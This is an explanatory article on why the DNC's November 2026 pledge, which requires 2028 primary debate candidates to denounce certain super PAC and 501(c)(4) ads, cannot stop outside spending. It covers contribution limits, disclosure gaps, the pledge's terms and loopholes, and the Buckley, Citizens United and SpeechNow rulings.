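# Why the DNC's 2028 debate pledge on outside ads cannot stop super PAC spending

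## Outside groups and the rules on campaign money

On 23 November 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) announced that candidates who want to appear in its 2028 presidential primary debates must sign and follow a pledge to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups. An outside group is any group, other than a candidate's campaign or a party committee, that spends on an election. These groups can keep running their ads whatever the candidates say, because candidates do not control the groups' money.

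The DNC, the Democratic Party's national governing body, writes the rules by which states choose delegates to the convention that nominates the party's presidential candidate, and it decides which debates are official. For 2028 the DNC (2026) plans twelve debates, the first in June 2027, with room for at most 20 candidates over two nights. Candidates qualify through polls and other signs of support, such as grassroots fundraising. Schneid (2026), in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money*, calls the debates a critical way for candidates to gain support, and a little-known candidate in a field of 20 probably has few other chances to reach a national audience alongside the front-runners. A candidate who answers questions on stage with a rival at any other event loses eligibility for future DNC debates, which leaves only town halls and similar events where candidates appear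 one at a time. Control over the debates gives the party leverage over candidates but not over outside groups. In *2028 Democratic Primary Process*, the DNC acknowledges that it lacks "the legal authority to ban super PACs or dark money groups".

### One donor with $5 million

American law sets different rules for political money depending on who receives it and who decides how to spend it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers those rules in federal races. To see how they work, take a donor with $5 million who wants to help one presidential candidate, and suppose that the limits for 2025–26 apply. (The FEC adjusts the main ones for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the figures for 2027–28 will probably be a little higher.)

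A donor with $5 million can give a candidate only $7,000 of it, which leaves $4,993,000. The limit for an individual is $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), and the primary and general election count separately, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. The campaign reports the donor's name to the FEC, and anyone can look it up.

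The donor may give more to a national party committee, up to $44,300 a year for general use. The DNC may also accept $132,900 a year for each of three special accounts, which pay for the convention, for recounts and other legal proceedings, and for the party's headquarters. The total is $443,000 a year, again under the donor's own name. An ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects limited gifts and passes money on to candidates, can take only $5,000 a year from the donor.

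A super PAC can take the whole $5 million in one cheque. Super PACs are federal political committees that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions because they give nothing to candidates and spend only on independent expenditures. An independent expenditure pays for a message that calls for a candidate's election or defeat, made without cooperating with any candidate or party. The Supreme Court has accepted caps on contributions to candidates as a guard against corruption, but it treats independent spending as speech that the government may not cap. If a super PAC planned its ads with the campaign, the law would count their cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

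The super PAC must name the donor in its regular reports to the FEC. According to the FEC's *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024), a television ad that no candidate has authorised must carry a spoken and a written statement of who is responsible for it. Viewers therefore hear the super PAC's name, which is often bland, but have to search the filings to find out who paid.

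A super PAC does not need the candidate's consent. The Campaign Legal Center's *No PAC Money Pledges Are in*, a guide to candidates' promises before the 2020 election, points out that a wealthy donor can ignore a candidate's pledge against super PACs and start one anyway. The candidate can do little more than disavow it.

The donor could also skip the super PAC and buy the ads personally, again with no cap on spending. This route is the most transparent, because the donor's own name goes on the ad. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the federal reporting statute, anyone who makes more than $250 of independent expenditures in a year must file a report and certify whether they coordinated with a candidate.

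A donor who prefers not to be named can give the $5 million to a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation named after its section of the tax code. It may spend on elections as long as politics is not its main activity, and it usually need not name its donors. Its spending on election ads is public. Under the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, a group that is not a political committee must report its independent expenditures once they reach $10,000 in a reporting period. Federal law also requires some information about contributors, and the FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* notes that a court decision, CREW v. FEC, changed part of that requirement. Large sums still reach elections through nonprofits that do not name their donors. Political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify is commonly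 called "dark money".

Companies and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own funds. A company can set up a PAC, which may collect up to $5,000 from each executive, board member or shareholder and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Companies and unions can also spend unlimited sums on independent ads or give unlimited sums to a super PAC. So if the donor owns a company, the company can write the $5 million cheque, and the super PAC's report will list the company. That listing makes the owner easy to identify if the company is a famous retailer, but not if it is a firm with no website and no products. Similarly, ads from a trade association, which companies in one industry fund through their dues, name the association and not the members who paid. Unions offer the donor little, because their money comes mainly from members' dues, but a union's own ads at least tell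 voters which union is behind them.

### Donors behind donors

Super PACs must disclose their donors, which dark money groups generally don't have to do. But a super PAC's donor can be another organisation, so the original source of the money can stay hidden. If someone gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which then gives $5 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's report accurately lists the nonprofit as its donor but doesn't name the original donor.

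The main super PACs in both parties routinely take money from nonprofits that keep their donors secret. According to Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, the four main super PACs that work to elect Republicans and Democrats to Congress raised $714.6 million between January 2025 and June 2026. More than a quarter of it came from four affiliated nonprofits with secret donors. For example, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, is affiliated with a nonprofit called One Nation. The two Republican super PACs took more secret money than the Democratic ones, and Issue One says the Republican groups abused secret contributions significantly more. But the Republican super PACs account for 58% of both the secret money and the total raised, so by these figures the two sides depend on secret money to the same degree.

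One Nation and its counterparts have existed for years, and anyone who follows politics knows which side they are on. Less is known about a new nonprofit. After the 2026 midterms, the New York Times found that one had funded a cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the campaign. According to Political Wire's account of the story, *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), the super PACs disclosed at least $26 million only as coming from a nonprofit with a patriotic name, which had formed just weeks earlier. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint, but even if it succeeds, voters cast their ballots without knowing where the nonprofit's money came from.

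### Disclosure after the vote

Timing can also hide a donor's name until after the election, even without a nonprofit. In 2026 the last regular report before the 3 November election covered activity up to 14 October. Committees filed the next report, covering 15 October to 23 November, on 3 December. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), described groups that delayed visible moves until after 14 October to avoid detection before the election.

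After the 20th day before an election, which in 2026 meant from 15 October, groups that are not political committees must report independent expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. The statute sets the same deadline for super PACs. These reports show that a group has bought ads for or against a candidate, but they do not list a super PAC's donors, whose names are not disclosed until its regular report.

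A candidate's campaign, by contrast, has to disclose any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours in the last weeks before an election. If a donor gave $3,500 to a candidate on 15 October 2026, the public would have known by 17 October. If the same donor gave $5 million to a super PAC that day, the public might not have found out until 3 December, a month after the election. A super PAC created in mid-October could raise and spend the full $5 million without naming any donor before the vote.

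Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms*, reports that MAGA Inc., the super PAC that backs President Donald Trump, spent more than $170 million in the final three weeks of the midterms, over a third of its total of about $471 million. The money may not have been donated late, however, because a super PAC can save contributions from donors it disclosed long before.

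### How much outside groups spend

Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, an unofficial tally of FEC filings, puts outside spending in the 474 House and Senate races at $3.69 billion. That is more than the $3.33 billion the candidates themselves reported raising through 22 October. Of the outside money, $1.91 billion went to help Republicans and $1.71 billion to help Democrats. About two thirds of the total paid for attacks on candidates and the rest for support. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, another unofficial tally, uses filings through 13 November and puts outside spending at about $4 billion, with $3.2 billion in general elections and $777.4 million in primaries. The two sites probably differ in which filings and races they count.

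It is harder to say how much of this is dark money. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, counted $1.4 billion from nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, more than six times the figure for the 2018 midterms. The count includes what the nonprofits gave to super PACs, so much of it is already in the totals above, and adding the two would count that money twice. The count is also too low, because it stops at the reports that groups file about two weeks before election day and leaves out many ads that criticise a politician without openly asking for a vote, including all such ads online and by post.

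The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found at least $1.9 billion from nonprofits and shell companies with secret donors in 2024, a presidential year. That was nearly double the previous record, set in 2020. It is unclear whether 2026 passed that total, because Legum's count leaves out the final weeks, when newly formed nonprofits write some of their largest cheques.

Companies are also spending more. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted $646 million in corporate spending on the 2026 federal elections through the second-quarter reports, already 40% more than the $461 million it counted for all of 2024. Cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies led the increase. Super PACs connected with artificial intelligence had spent more than $50 million by July, according to Fortune (2026).

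Spending on this scale does not reliably win elections. PaidForPolitics found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but that only 44% of the money in general elections backed a winner. The 44% figure mostly reflects a very good year for Democrats. The Senate Leadership Fund spent $345.1 million, 3% of it on the winning side, while WinSenate, a group on the Democratic side, spent $281.5 million, all of it on the winning side. Such lopsided results should not be attributed to the ads.

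In primaries, the contests that concern the DNC, 54% of the outside money backed the eventual nominee. That share alone does not show whether the ads moved votes, since donors also like to back candidates who are already ahead. Still, a large ad campaign can probably sway more voters in a primary than in November, because all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know little else about them.

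## The DNC pledge of November 2026

Candidates who sign the Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge promise to denounce super PAC and 501(c)(4) ads that support them or attack their Democratic rivals. The DNC concedes that it cannot legally ban such groups, so the pledge puts every obligation on the candidates. Some Democratic governors object to other terms, which restrict the money that candidates raise and spend with party committees.

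The DNC bases the pledge on its charter, which empowers it to provide "a code of fair campaign practices" for presidential candidates. It also uses access to debates to protect its primary calendar. The DNC says its delegate selection rules require candidates who want to debate to denounce any effort to campaign for them in a contest that the party has not approved.

### How the rule arose

The DNC's leadership resisted proposals of this kind for years. Moore (2026) reports in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* that the DNC refused in September 2022 and again in February 2023 to let its Resolutions Committee vote on a resolution about dark money in party primaries.

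Ken Martin became DNC chair in February 2025. CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race* describes ending dark money in politics as one of his signature causes. In August 2025 he proposed a resolution promising to rid the party's presidential primaries of "unlimited corporate and dark money", starting with the 2028 cycle. The Resolutions Committee backed it unanimously and the DNC's members passed it. Moore notes that the DNC also recognised in the resolution that a full remedy would have to come from Congress, including a constitutional amendment to overturn decisions such as *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that let companies and unions spend unlimited amounts on independent ads.

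A task force then worked on the details and gave Martin its recommendations in late June 2026. The pledge that followed in November falls well short of the resolution's language, because a candidate can denounce an ad without eliminating any of the money behind it. According to Moore, it is still the first enforceable plan the DNC has released against this kind of spending in its presidential primary.

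The 2026 midterms gave the party more reason to act. Moore reports that special interest groups spent tens of millions of dollars in Democratic primaries through front PACs, committees that obscure who is behind them. Catalini (2026), in *Democrats announce 2028 presidential primary debate plans*, reports that this spending worsened tensions among Democrats and that the DNC wants to avoid a repeat in the presidential race. Corruption was also a good issue for the party in November, when more than half of voters in the AP Voter Poll called government corruption "crucial" to their vote for Congress. A person close to Martin told Otterbein (2026), in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*, that Democrats wanted to "double down on successful messaging from the midterms". So the DNC probably values the pledge partly as a message to voters, whatever its effect on spending.

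### Which ads count

The pledge covers an ad only if the ad meets several conditions. The table combines the terms on the DNC's 2028 page with the exclusions Moore lists.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups | Unions, trade associations, companies, LLCs and any other spender |
| Medium | Television, radio, digital, billboards, mail | Text messages, door-to-door canvassing, robocalls |
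| Message | Promotes or opposes a Democratic presidential candidate | Attacks only Republicans |
| Contest | 2028 presidential primary | General election; House and Senate primaries |

The first row leaves wealthy donors with several ways around the pledge. If the donor with $5 million gives it to a super PAC, and the super PAC buys television ads for candidate A, A may have to denounce them. If the donor or the donor's company buys the same ads directly, nobody has to denounce them, because the pledge covers only the two kinds of organisation.

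Some of the exempt routes, such as trade associations and LLCs (limited liability companies) with obscure owners, are also less transparent than super PACs, which must report their donors. The terms therefore exempt some spending with hidden donors while covering some with public donors, even though the DNC presents them as a response to dark money.

It is unclear how much money would move to the exempt routes. Super PACs are convenient because they can pool unlimited sums from many donors. A company formed mainly to buy election ads would probably have to register as a political committee, which would bring it back under the pledge. The personal route works for a billionaire acting alone but not for 30 donors who want to share costs and staff. Many donors may not bother to avoid a denunciation, since it does so little harm.

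Unions are among the Democratic Party's closest allies, which may help explain their exemption. It benefits candidates with strong union support, because unions can advertise for them without requiring anything of the candidates. But the exemption doesn't cover a union that spends through its own super PAC, because that counts as super PAC spending.

The limits on which media the pledge covers matter less for persuading a national audience, which is done mostly through television and digital ads, but they matter for turning out voters. A super PAC could pay thousands of people to knock on doors for A in an early state, and A would not have to denounce it.

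The DNC will sometimes have to judge whether an ad "promotes" a candidacy. An ad that attacks a Republican and mentions no Democrat is clearly exempt. But suppose a 501(c)(4) runs digital ads in mid-2027 that praise Governor A for lowering drug prices and never mention the presidency. The group could describe them as health care advocacy, and A's rivals would say they were campaign ads. The DNC's 2028 page gives no test for such cases.

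The general election exemption also leaves outside groups free to raise money and build their operations for that election throughout the primary season. A super PAC can collect large sums in 2027, hire staff and gather voter data, and no candidate has to comment on it until it pays for a covered ad.

### From complaint to denunciation

The process starts when a rival campaign whose candidate has signed the pledge complains about an ad. Each campaign appoints one person to deal with the DNC on these matters, and only that person may report an ad. The DNC evaluates the complaint and, before the qualifying period for each debate, tells the campaigns whether anyone has to denounce the ad. Its 2028 page does not specify who within the DNC will decide or whether a campaign can appeal.

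If the DNC upholds the complaint, it will send the campaign a standard statement of denunciation to complete. A public tracker on the DNC's website will show the complaints, their status and the denunciations.

Who must complete the statement depends on whether the ad supports or attacks a candidate. Suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, are running and have all signed.

A super PAC spends $5 million on a television ad that praises A's record as a governor. C's campaign reports the ad, and the DNC agrees that it falls under the pledge. A must denounce the spending. B, C and D do not have to do anything, because the ad does not attack anyone. Once A has completed the statement, A can debate, and the super PAC can keep running the ad as often as it likes.

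Suppose that a 501(c)(4) group with secret donors sends voters leaflets attacking B. If B's campaign reports the leaflets and the DNC upholds the complaint, A, C and D must all denounce the spending, even if they had never heard of the group. B, as the target, does not have to, so one attack ad in a field of 20 candidates could produce 19 denunciations.

The DNC requires all of candidate B's opponents to denounce an ad that attacks B. Such an ad often gives no clue about which rival the sponsor prefers, and the sponsor may just want B to lose, so the rule saves the DNC from guessing whom the ad was meant to help. The drawback is that the candidate the group wants to help signs the same statement as everyone else, so voters learn nothing about who benefits.

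An ad that both praises candidate A and attacks candidate B would presumably count as an attack, so candidates A, C and D would all have to denounce it.

The DNC's published terms require only the statement from a candidate. The candidate does not have to pay a penalty for the help or ask the group to stop. Under the People's Pledge, a 2012 agreement between two Massachusetts Senate candidates, the candidate who benefited from an outside ad had to give money to charity. The DNC does require a campaign to refund party money if the campaign asked for forbidden spending. With an independent ad there is nothing to refund, because the campaign never had the money.

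### The debate schedule and the penalty

The DNC can enforce the pledge only while candidates want to get into a debate. It has announced twelve debates, five in 2027 and seven in 2028. The first two are planned for June and July 2027 and the last for March 2028, although the schedule may change. All the debates in the early-voting states will be in 2028. In January 2027 the DNC will publish the dates and locations of the first two debates, along with the polling and fundraising criteria candidates must meet.

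Before each debate, the media partners will announce which candidates have qualified, and compliance with the pledge will be one of the conditions. Moore explains that a candidate who has not made a required denunciation by the deadline cannot take part in debates until they comply. The denunciation is all they need to return, so a candidate who holds out may miss only one debate if they make it before the next deadline.

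Campaigns will also face deadlines for filing complaints, which the DNC has promised to announce in the coming months. A complaint that misses the deadline for one debate counts towards the next. Suppose the deadline for the July 2027 debate is 1 July and a new super PAC starts advertising for candidate A on 2 July. A can debate in July without mentioning the ads, and whether A must denounce them comes up only before the next debate, perhaps weeks or months later.

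This delay matters most at the end of the schedule, because after the deadline for the last debate, the DNC can no longer withhold a debate from a candidate who ignores a complaint. If that debate is in March 2028 and the contest is still open, groups could spend heavily in the remaining primaries, which usually run into June.

The pledge covers spending before a candidate enters the race. If a super PAC runs ads promoting candidate A in the spring of 2027 and A launches a campaign in May, A must denounce those ads if a rival reports them and the DNC upholds the complaint. Without this rule, candidates could have delayed their launch while friendly groups introduced them to voters. The DNC published the pledge before any major candidate had launched a campaign, so nobody can complain that the rules changed partway through the race.

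The DNC may not be willing to exclude a front-runner. *The DNC Just Showed How Little Power It Has* (Cillizza, 2026) raises the problem of what happens if the party's biggest names break the rules. A debate without the leading candidates would be of little use to voters or television networks, and candidates know this. They have already used their leverage over the schedule. The DNC considered starting debates in April or May 2027, as some campaigns and networks wanted, but at least three potential campaigns said they would not take part that early, and the first debate is now in June (Merica and Arnsdorf, 2026, *Dems to open 2028 primary debates in June after pushback*).

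But the pledge requires much less than an early start to a presidential campaign. A front-runner who refuses to complete a short statement would have to explain to Democratic voters why a super PAC's ads do not deserve criticism, and most would presumably rather sign. Because complying is easy, few candidates have a good reason to test the penalty, which makes it easier to enforce. For the same reason, near-perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anything about the ads.

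### One denunciation per group

A candidate has to denounce each organisation's spending only once, however much it spends. Suppose a super PAC spends $1 million praising Candidate A in July 2027, and A denounces it. If the super PAC then spends $50 million on A's behalf in January and February 2028, when people are voting, A does not have to denounce it again. The denunciation may therefore come months before most voters are paying attention.

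This limit has a practical justification, because a large super PAC can produce dozens of ads, and separate complaints about each would swamp the DNC and fill the tracker with identical statements. But it favours candidates whose supporters work through one big super PAC over those backed by many small groups, since each new group can trigger a new denunciation. It also gives donors who want to spare a candidate trouble a reason to give to a group that the candidate has already denounced.

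The limit applies to each candidate separately. If the super PAC that praised A later attacks B, then C and D have to denounce it for the first time, but A has already done so and does not have to do it again.

### Only rivals can complain

Only the campaigns of candidates who have signed the pledge can file complaints. Journalists, voters and watchdog groups can publish what they find and hope that a campaign uses it.

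Rival campaigns have the staff and the motive to watch each other's supporters. If a super PAC advertises for one candidate, all the others gain from making that candidate criticise it in public. But if every leading candidate has a friendly super PAC, campaigns may sometimes prefer to say nothing, because complaining about a rival's supporters invites a complaint about their own. The leading campaigns could reach an unspoken truce, and candidates without a super PAC would then have to report the ads.

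The target of an attack ad has the strongest reason to report it. Other campaigns have little to gain, because their own candidates would also have to denounce the ad. If the target has not signed the pledge, the target's campaign cannot report the ad, and it may go unreported. A candidate who stays out of the debates therefore also gives up the power to make rivals denounce attacks.

### Raising money for super PACs

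The DNC's published terms do not bar candidates from raising money for super PACs. *When the Rules Meet Reality* (Hornedo, 2026), by a lawyer who has worked in election law, summarises the pledge as three requirements: to denounce outside ads, not to request or approve local party ads, and not to enter joint fundraising agreements with party committees. The DNC's page does let campaigns report "raising or spending" that breaks the pledge, but the only fundraising the published terms restrict is joint fundraising with the party.

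This omission is significant because it leaves alone one of the main ways candidates show donors that they approve of a super PAC. Otterbein reports that most of the likely Democratic candidates were expected to rely on super PACs, and that candidates have often approved of the groups set up to help them. In 2012, for example, President Barack Obama's team openly promoted a super PAC that supported him. Under the pledge, a candidate could denounce a super PAC's ads and later help it raise money within the limits of federal law.

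Doing so would be embarrassing, though, so the pledge might have some effect. A reporter could publish the candidate's statement from the DNC tracker next to a photograph from the super PAC's fundraiser. Some candidates may therefore keep more distance from their super PACs, and some donors may give less to a group that the candidate has formally denounced. But donors who follow politics closely will know that the statement was compulsory.

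### Reactions

Support for some action against outside money has spread beyond the party's left. DNC's *WTAS* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, lists endorsements from progressives such as Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and also from Representative Jason Crow, whom Otterbein describes as more moderate. Jaime Harrison, Martin's predecessor, also endorsed the pledge. He chaired the DNC in 2022 and 2023, when it refused to let the Resolutions Committee vote.

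Supporters mostly describe the pledge as a beginning. Sanders called it "a major step forward" and wants the party to extend the effort to Senate and House primaries. Representatives Greg Casar, Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, who lead the political committee of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said Congress should ban super PACs. Warren hopes candidates will "embrace" the pledge and not merely take it. That hope is reasonable, because a candidate who truly wants a group to stop spending has more influence over its donors than one who only takes the pledge.

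Some of the praise overstates what the pledge does. Sanders spoke of ending super PAC influence at the presidential level, but the pledge does not prevent any super PAC from spending money. Crow said that it "increases transparency". The tracker will list in one place the groups that campaigns complain about, but it will not reveal their donors. Tiffany Muller, who leads End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, was more precise. The DNC quotes Muller as saying that the party is "discouraging" the use of super PACs and dark money groups.

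Some critics doubted that the pledge would achieve much. In *With 2028 debates announcement, DNC leans into performative politics, offers little details*, Tharp (2026) gathered feedback from political operatives and dismissed the announcement as performative. In *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*, written for the campaign industry, Greenwood (2026) questioned how far the pledge would restrict what super PACs do.

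Rahm Emanuel, a former Chicago mayor and White House chief of staff, worried that the pledge might harm candidates. He and other Democrats doubted that candidates could safely condemn super PACs when nothing prevents those groups from attacking them, according to Chastain (2026) in *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless*.

Whether Emanuel is right depends on how donors respond. The pledge does not stop a friendly super PAC from answering an attack, so if donors treat denunciations as a formality, candidates will be no more defenceless than before, and the critics who call the pledge performative will be right. If donors take denunciations seriously, the pledge will reduce spending, but probably unevenly, because a group that supports candidate A has some reason to respect A's wishes, while a group that wants to defeat A has none and may not be swayed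 by A's rivals either. Supportive ads could then decline while the attacks continue, as Emanuel fears. It seems more likely that donors will treat the denunciations as a formality, since everyone will know that candidates have to make them in order to debate.

The pledge may also help some candidates more than others. Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, calls it an institutional triumph for progressives and argues that every candidate will now have to use their language. A candidate who already campaigns against billionaires can easily denounce a super PAC, while one who depends on wealthy donors has to criticise those donors' spending in public. But Rahmanan also points out that candidates may keep benefiting from money they condemn. If so, the progressive advantage is mostly rhetorical.

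Conservative commentary criticised the pledge on different grounds. *Can Democrats stop 'dark money' by denouncing it?* (Lauer, 2026) argues that the pledge cannot stop independent spending and that it threatens free association. The first point is correct, and the DNC accepts it. The second is harder to defend for outside groups, which keep their right to organise and advertise. Whether a party may impose such a condition on its own candidates is a separate legal question.

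Martin called the pledge an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie, 2026, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*) and has not claimed that it solves the problem.

By 6 December the DNC had not announced any change to the terms. Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, had told Politico that "active negotiations" were under way and that few of the governors who enter the race would sign without a change, according to Hornedo. An unnamed DNC official told Politico that the rules were final. The governors are complaining about fundraising and the federal campaign accounts that members of Congress can bring into the race. Beshear proposes letting each candidate raise money jointly with one state party. That change would not affect the terms on outside ads.

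## Buckley, Citizens United and SpeechNow: why the law cannot cap independent spending

Congress has far more power than the DNC, but even Congress cannot limit what outside groups spend. Three court rulings, one from 1976 and two from 2010, bar such limits under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Each ruling depends on a judgement about whether money spent without a candidate's cooperation can corrupt that candidate.

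### Buckley v. Valeo (1976)

After the 1972 election exposed a series of abuses, Congress rewrote the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974 and capped almost every kind of campaign money. An individual could give a candidate $1,000 per election, and no more than $25,000 a year in total to candidates and committees. Anyone other than a campaign, a party or the press could spend only $1,000 a year urging a particular candidate's election or defeat. The law also capped total campaign spending and how much of their own money candidates could spend. It required campaigns to disclose their donors, offered public money to presidential candidates and created the FEC.

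The law's challengers came from both left and right. According to the FEC's case summary, *Buckley v. Valeo*, Senator James Buckley of New York and former senator Eugene McCarthy sued in January 1975, alongside groups such as the New York Civil Liberties Union and the American Conservative Union. They argued that a limit on political money is a limit on speech, because nobody can reach many voters without spending money. The law's defenders replied that it regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the law.

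In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions to candidates but struck down the caps on independent spending. It gave two reasons for treating them differently.

The first was that a cap on gifts restricts speech much less than a cap on spending does. A $10,000 gift to a candidate expresses the same support as a $1,000 gift and explains it no better. The candidate decides what message the money pays for. A donor who has reached the limit can still volunteer, make speeches and buy ads. But a cap on spending limits how many people a speaker can reach, since leaflets, halls and airtime all cost money. The justices noted that the $1,000 limit on independent spending would have made it a crime to buy a single quarter-page ad about a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

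The second reason was that gifts are more dangerous. A candidate who needs money may promise official favours in return for it, which lawyers call a *quid pro quo*. The justices were almost as worried about the appearance of such deals, which could destroy public confidence in government even if few took place. They rejected the challengers' argument that bribery laws and disclosure would be enough, reasoning that bribery laws catch only the most blatant deals and that disclosure is only a partial remedy. Congress could therefore cap large gifts even if most large donors wanted nothing improper.

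The justices doubted that the cap on independent spending would prevent much corruption. To keep the law from being unconstitutionally vague, they read it as covering only ads with explicit words such as "vote for" or "defeat". Anyone who wanted to buy influence could then leave out those words and spend freely. The caps on gifts already covered any ad planned with a campaign. The justices thought that an ad made independently might help the candidate little or even backfire, and that the spender and the candidate would have had less opportunity to make a deal. They wrote cautiously that independent spending did not "presently appear" to pose dangers comparable to those of large gifts.

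Defenders of the law also wanted to make the influence of rich and poor more equal. The justices rejected that aim, writing that restricting some people's speech so that others are better heard is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment." Since then, the main accepted ground for limiting campaign money has been preventing corruption and its appearance, which is why lawyers speak of an anti-corruption test.

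Eight justices took part in Buckley. The list of who joined each part of the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, shows that seven voted to strike down the cap on independent spending. Six voted to uphold the cap on gifts to candidates. Only five believed that the Constitution treats the two differently, a distinction that has governed American campaign money for 50 years. Justice Byron White would have upheld both caps, while Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down both.

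The 1974 law would have limited the donor with $5 million to spending $1,000 a year on ads for a presidential candidate, but after *Buckley* the donor could spend the whole $5 million.

### Citizens United v. FEC (2010)

*Buckley* did not settle whether companies and unions had the same freedom. A separate federal law barred them from using their own funds for election ads, and the Supreme Court upheld a similar state ban on companies in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), reasoning that corporate wealth could distort elections. In 2002 Congress extended the federal ban to broadcast, cable and satellite ads that merely named a federal candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. Companies and unions could no longer avoid the ban on such ads by leaving out the words "vote for", a weakness the justices had identified in 1976.

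Citizens United is a conservative nonprofit corporation that had an annual budget of about $12 million, mostly from individuals and a small share from companies. In January 2008 it released *Hillary: The Movie*, a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. A cable company had offered to show the film on demand for $1.2 million, but the group feared prosecution if it accepted. According to the FEC, it had already gone to court in December 2007.

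The group could have won on narrow grounds. It argued, for example, that the law should not apply to a film that viewers choose to watch, or to a nonprofit that gets nearly all its money from individuals. The justices rejected these arguments and, after hearing the case a second time, considered whether the whole ban was constitutional.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by a 5–4 vote. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, which overruled *Austin*. He first argued that if the government could silence companies because of their wealth, it could also silence newspapers and broadcasters, most of which are companies too. Congress had exempted the media from the ban, but Kennedy saw no principled way to decide which companies count as media. He also noted that most companies are not large. Of the three million businesses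 in the US Chamber of Commerce, 96% had fewer than 100 employees.

The second argument concerns corruption, and here the majority went further than *Buckley* in two ways.

One was to define corruption narrowly. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court had accepted that Congress could act against donors who buy access to officials or gain undue influence over them. Kennedy limited corruption to exchanges of money for political favours. He wrote that elected officials naturally favour the people who support them and that "ingratiation and access" are not corruption.

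The majority also dropped the 1976 ruling's cautious "presently" and concluded that independent spending does not "give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". Kennedy cited the 26 states that already let companies spend independently, where the government did not claim that the money had corrupted politics. He also cited the court record from *McConnell*, which ran to more than 100,000 pages and contained no direct example of a vote traded for independent spending.

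Billionaires have been free to spend without limit since *Buckley*, though *Citizens United* often gets the blame. The 2010 ruling helps a donor with $5 million only if the donor wants to use a company's money. If the Court reversed only *Citizens United*, the donor could still personally buy $5 million of ads.

### SpeechNow.org v. FEC (2010)

The donor could spend $5 million alone but could still give only $5,000 a year to a group that pooled money for independent ads.

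SpeechNow, which challenged this limit in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (Sentelle, 2010), was a small nonprofit association. Its president, David Keating, wanted to run ads against candidates who in his view did not sufficiently support the First Amendment. The group planned to take money only from individuals and to make only independent expenditures. Five people were ready to give a total of $121,700, including $110,000 from Fred Young. For 2008, the group had planned ads against two members of Congress that would have cost about $12,000 to produce and about $400,000 to air.

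Under the cap, the five donors could have given only $15,200 between them, enough to produce the ads but not to keep them on television for long. Young could legally have spent his $110,000 on ads of his own, but the cap stopped him from pooling it with other people's money.

The FEC's draft advice was that SpeechNow counted as a political committee and had to obey the limits. SpeechNow sued, and a district judge refused to suspend the cap. According to the FEC, the judge thought the cap guarded against corruption and stopped wealthy donors from hiding behind groups with misleading names.

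The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on 27 January 2010, six days after the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United*. The FEC argued that candidates are grateful to groups that help them and to those groups' donors, who can then expect better access and more influence. Chief Judge David Sentelle, writing for all nine judges, replied that whatever merit this argument once had, it had none after *Citizens United*. He reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations that fund only independent spending. The court did not need to decide how much protection donations deserve as speech. The cap burdened donors somewhat and the government had no valid reason for it, so the court struck it down.

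The nine judges included Merrick Garland and Brett Kavanaugh, whom presidents of opposite parties later nominated to the Supreme Court. Their agreement suggests the result followed fairly directly from *Citizens United* and did not depend on the judges' politics.

The ruling covered only gifts from individuals to groups that spend independently. Later in 2010 the FEC allowed such groups to take unlimited money from companies and unions as well. People now call these groups super PACs, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The Justice Department did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision on the cap, so the legal basis for super PACs is an appeals court's reading of *Citizens United*. This encourages states that want to limit super PACs, such as Maine, to try.

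### The argument in seven steps

Taken together, the three rulings make one argument:

1. Spending money to communicate with voters is part of speech, so a cap on spending is a cap on speech.
2. This holds for companies and unions as well as for individuals.
3. The government may limit such spending only to prevent corruption or the appearance of corruption, and not to make citizens' influence more equal.
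4. Corruption means exchanging money for official favours. Gratitude and access do not count.
5. Spending that nobody has arranged with a candidate neither corrupts the candidate nor appears to.
6. The government therefore may not cap independent spending.
7. A gift that only pays for independent spending cannot corrupt either, so the government may not cap gifts to groups that do nothing else.

*Buckley* supplied the first and third steps and a cautious version of the fifth. *Citizens United* added the second and fourth and made the fifth categorical. *SpeechNow* drew the conclusion in the seventh.

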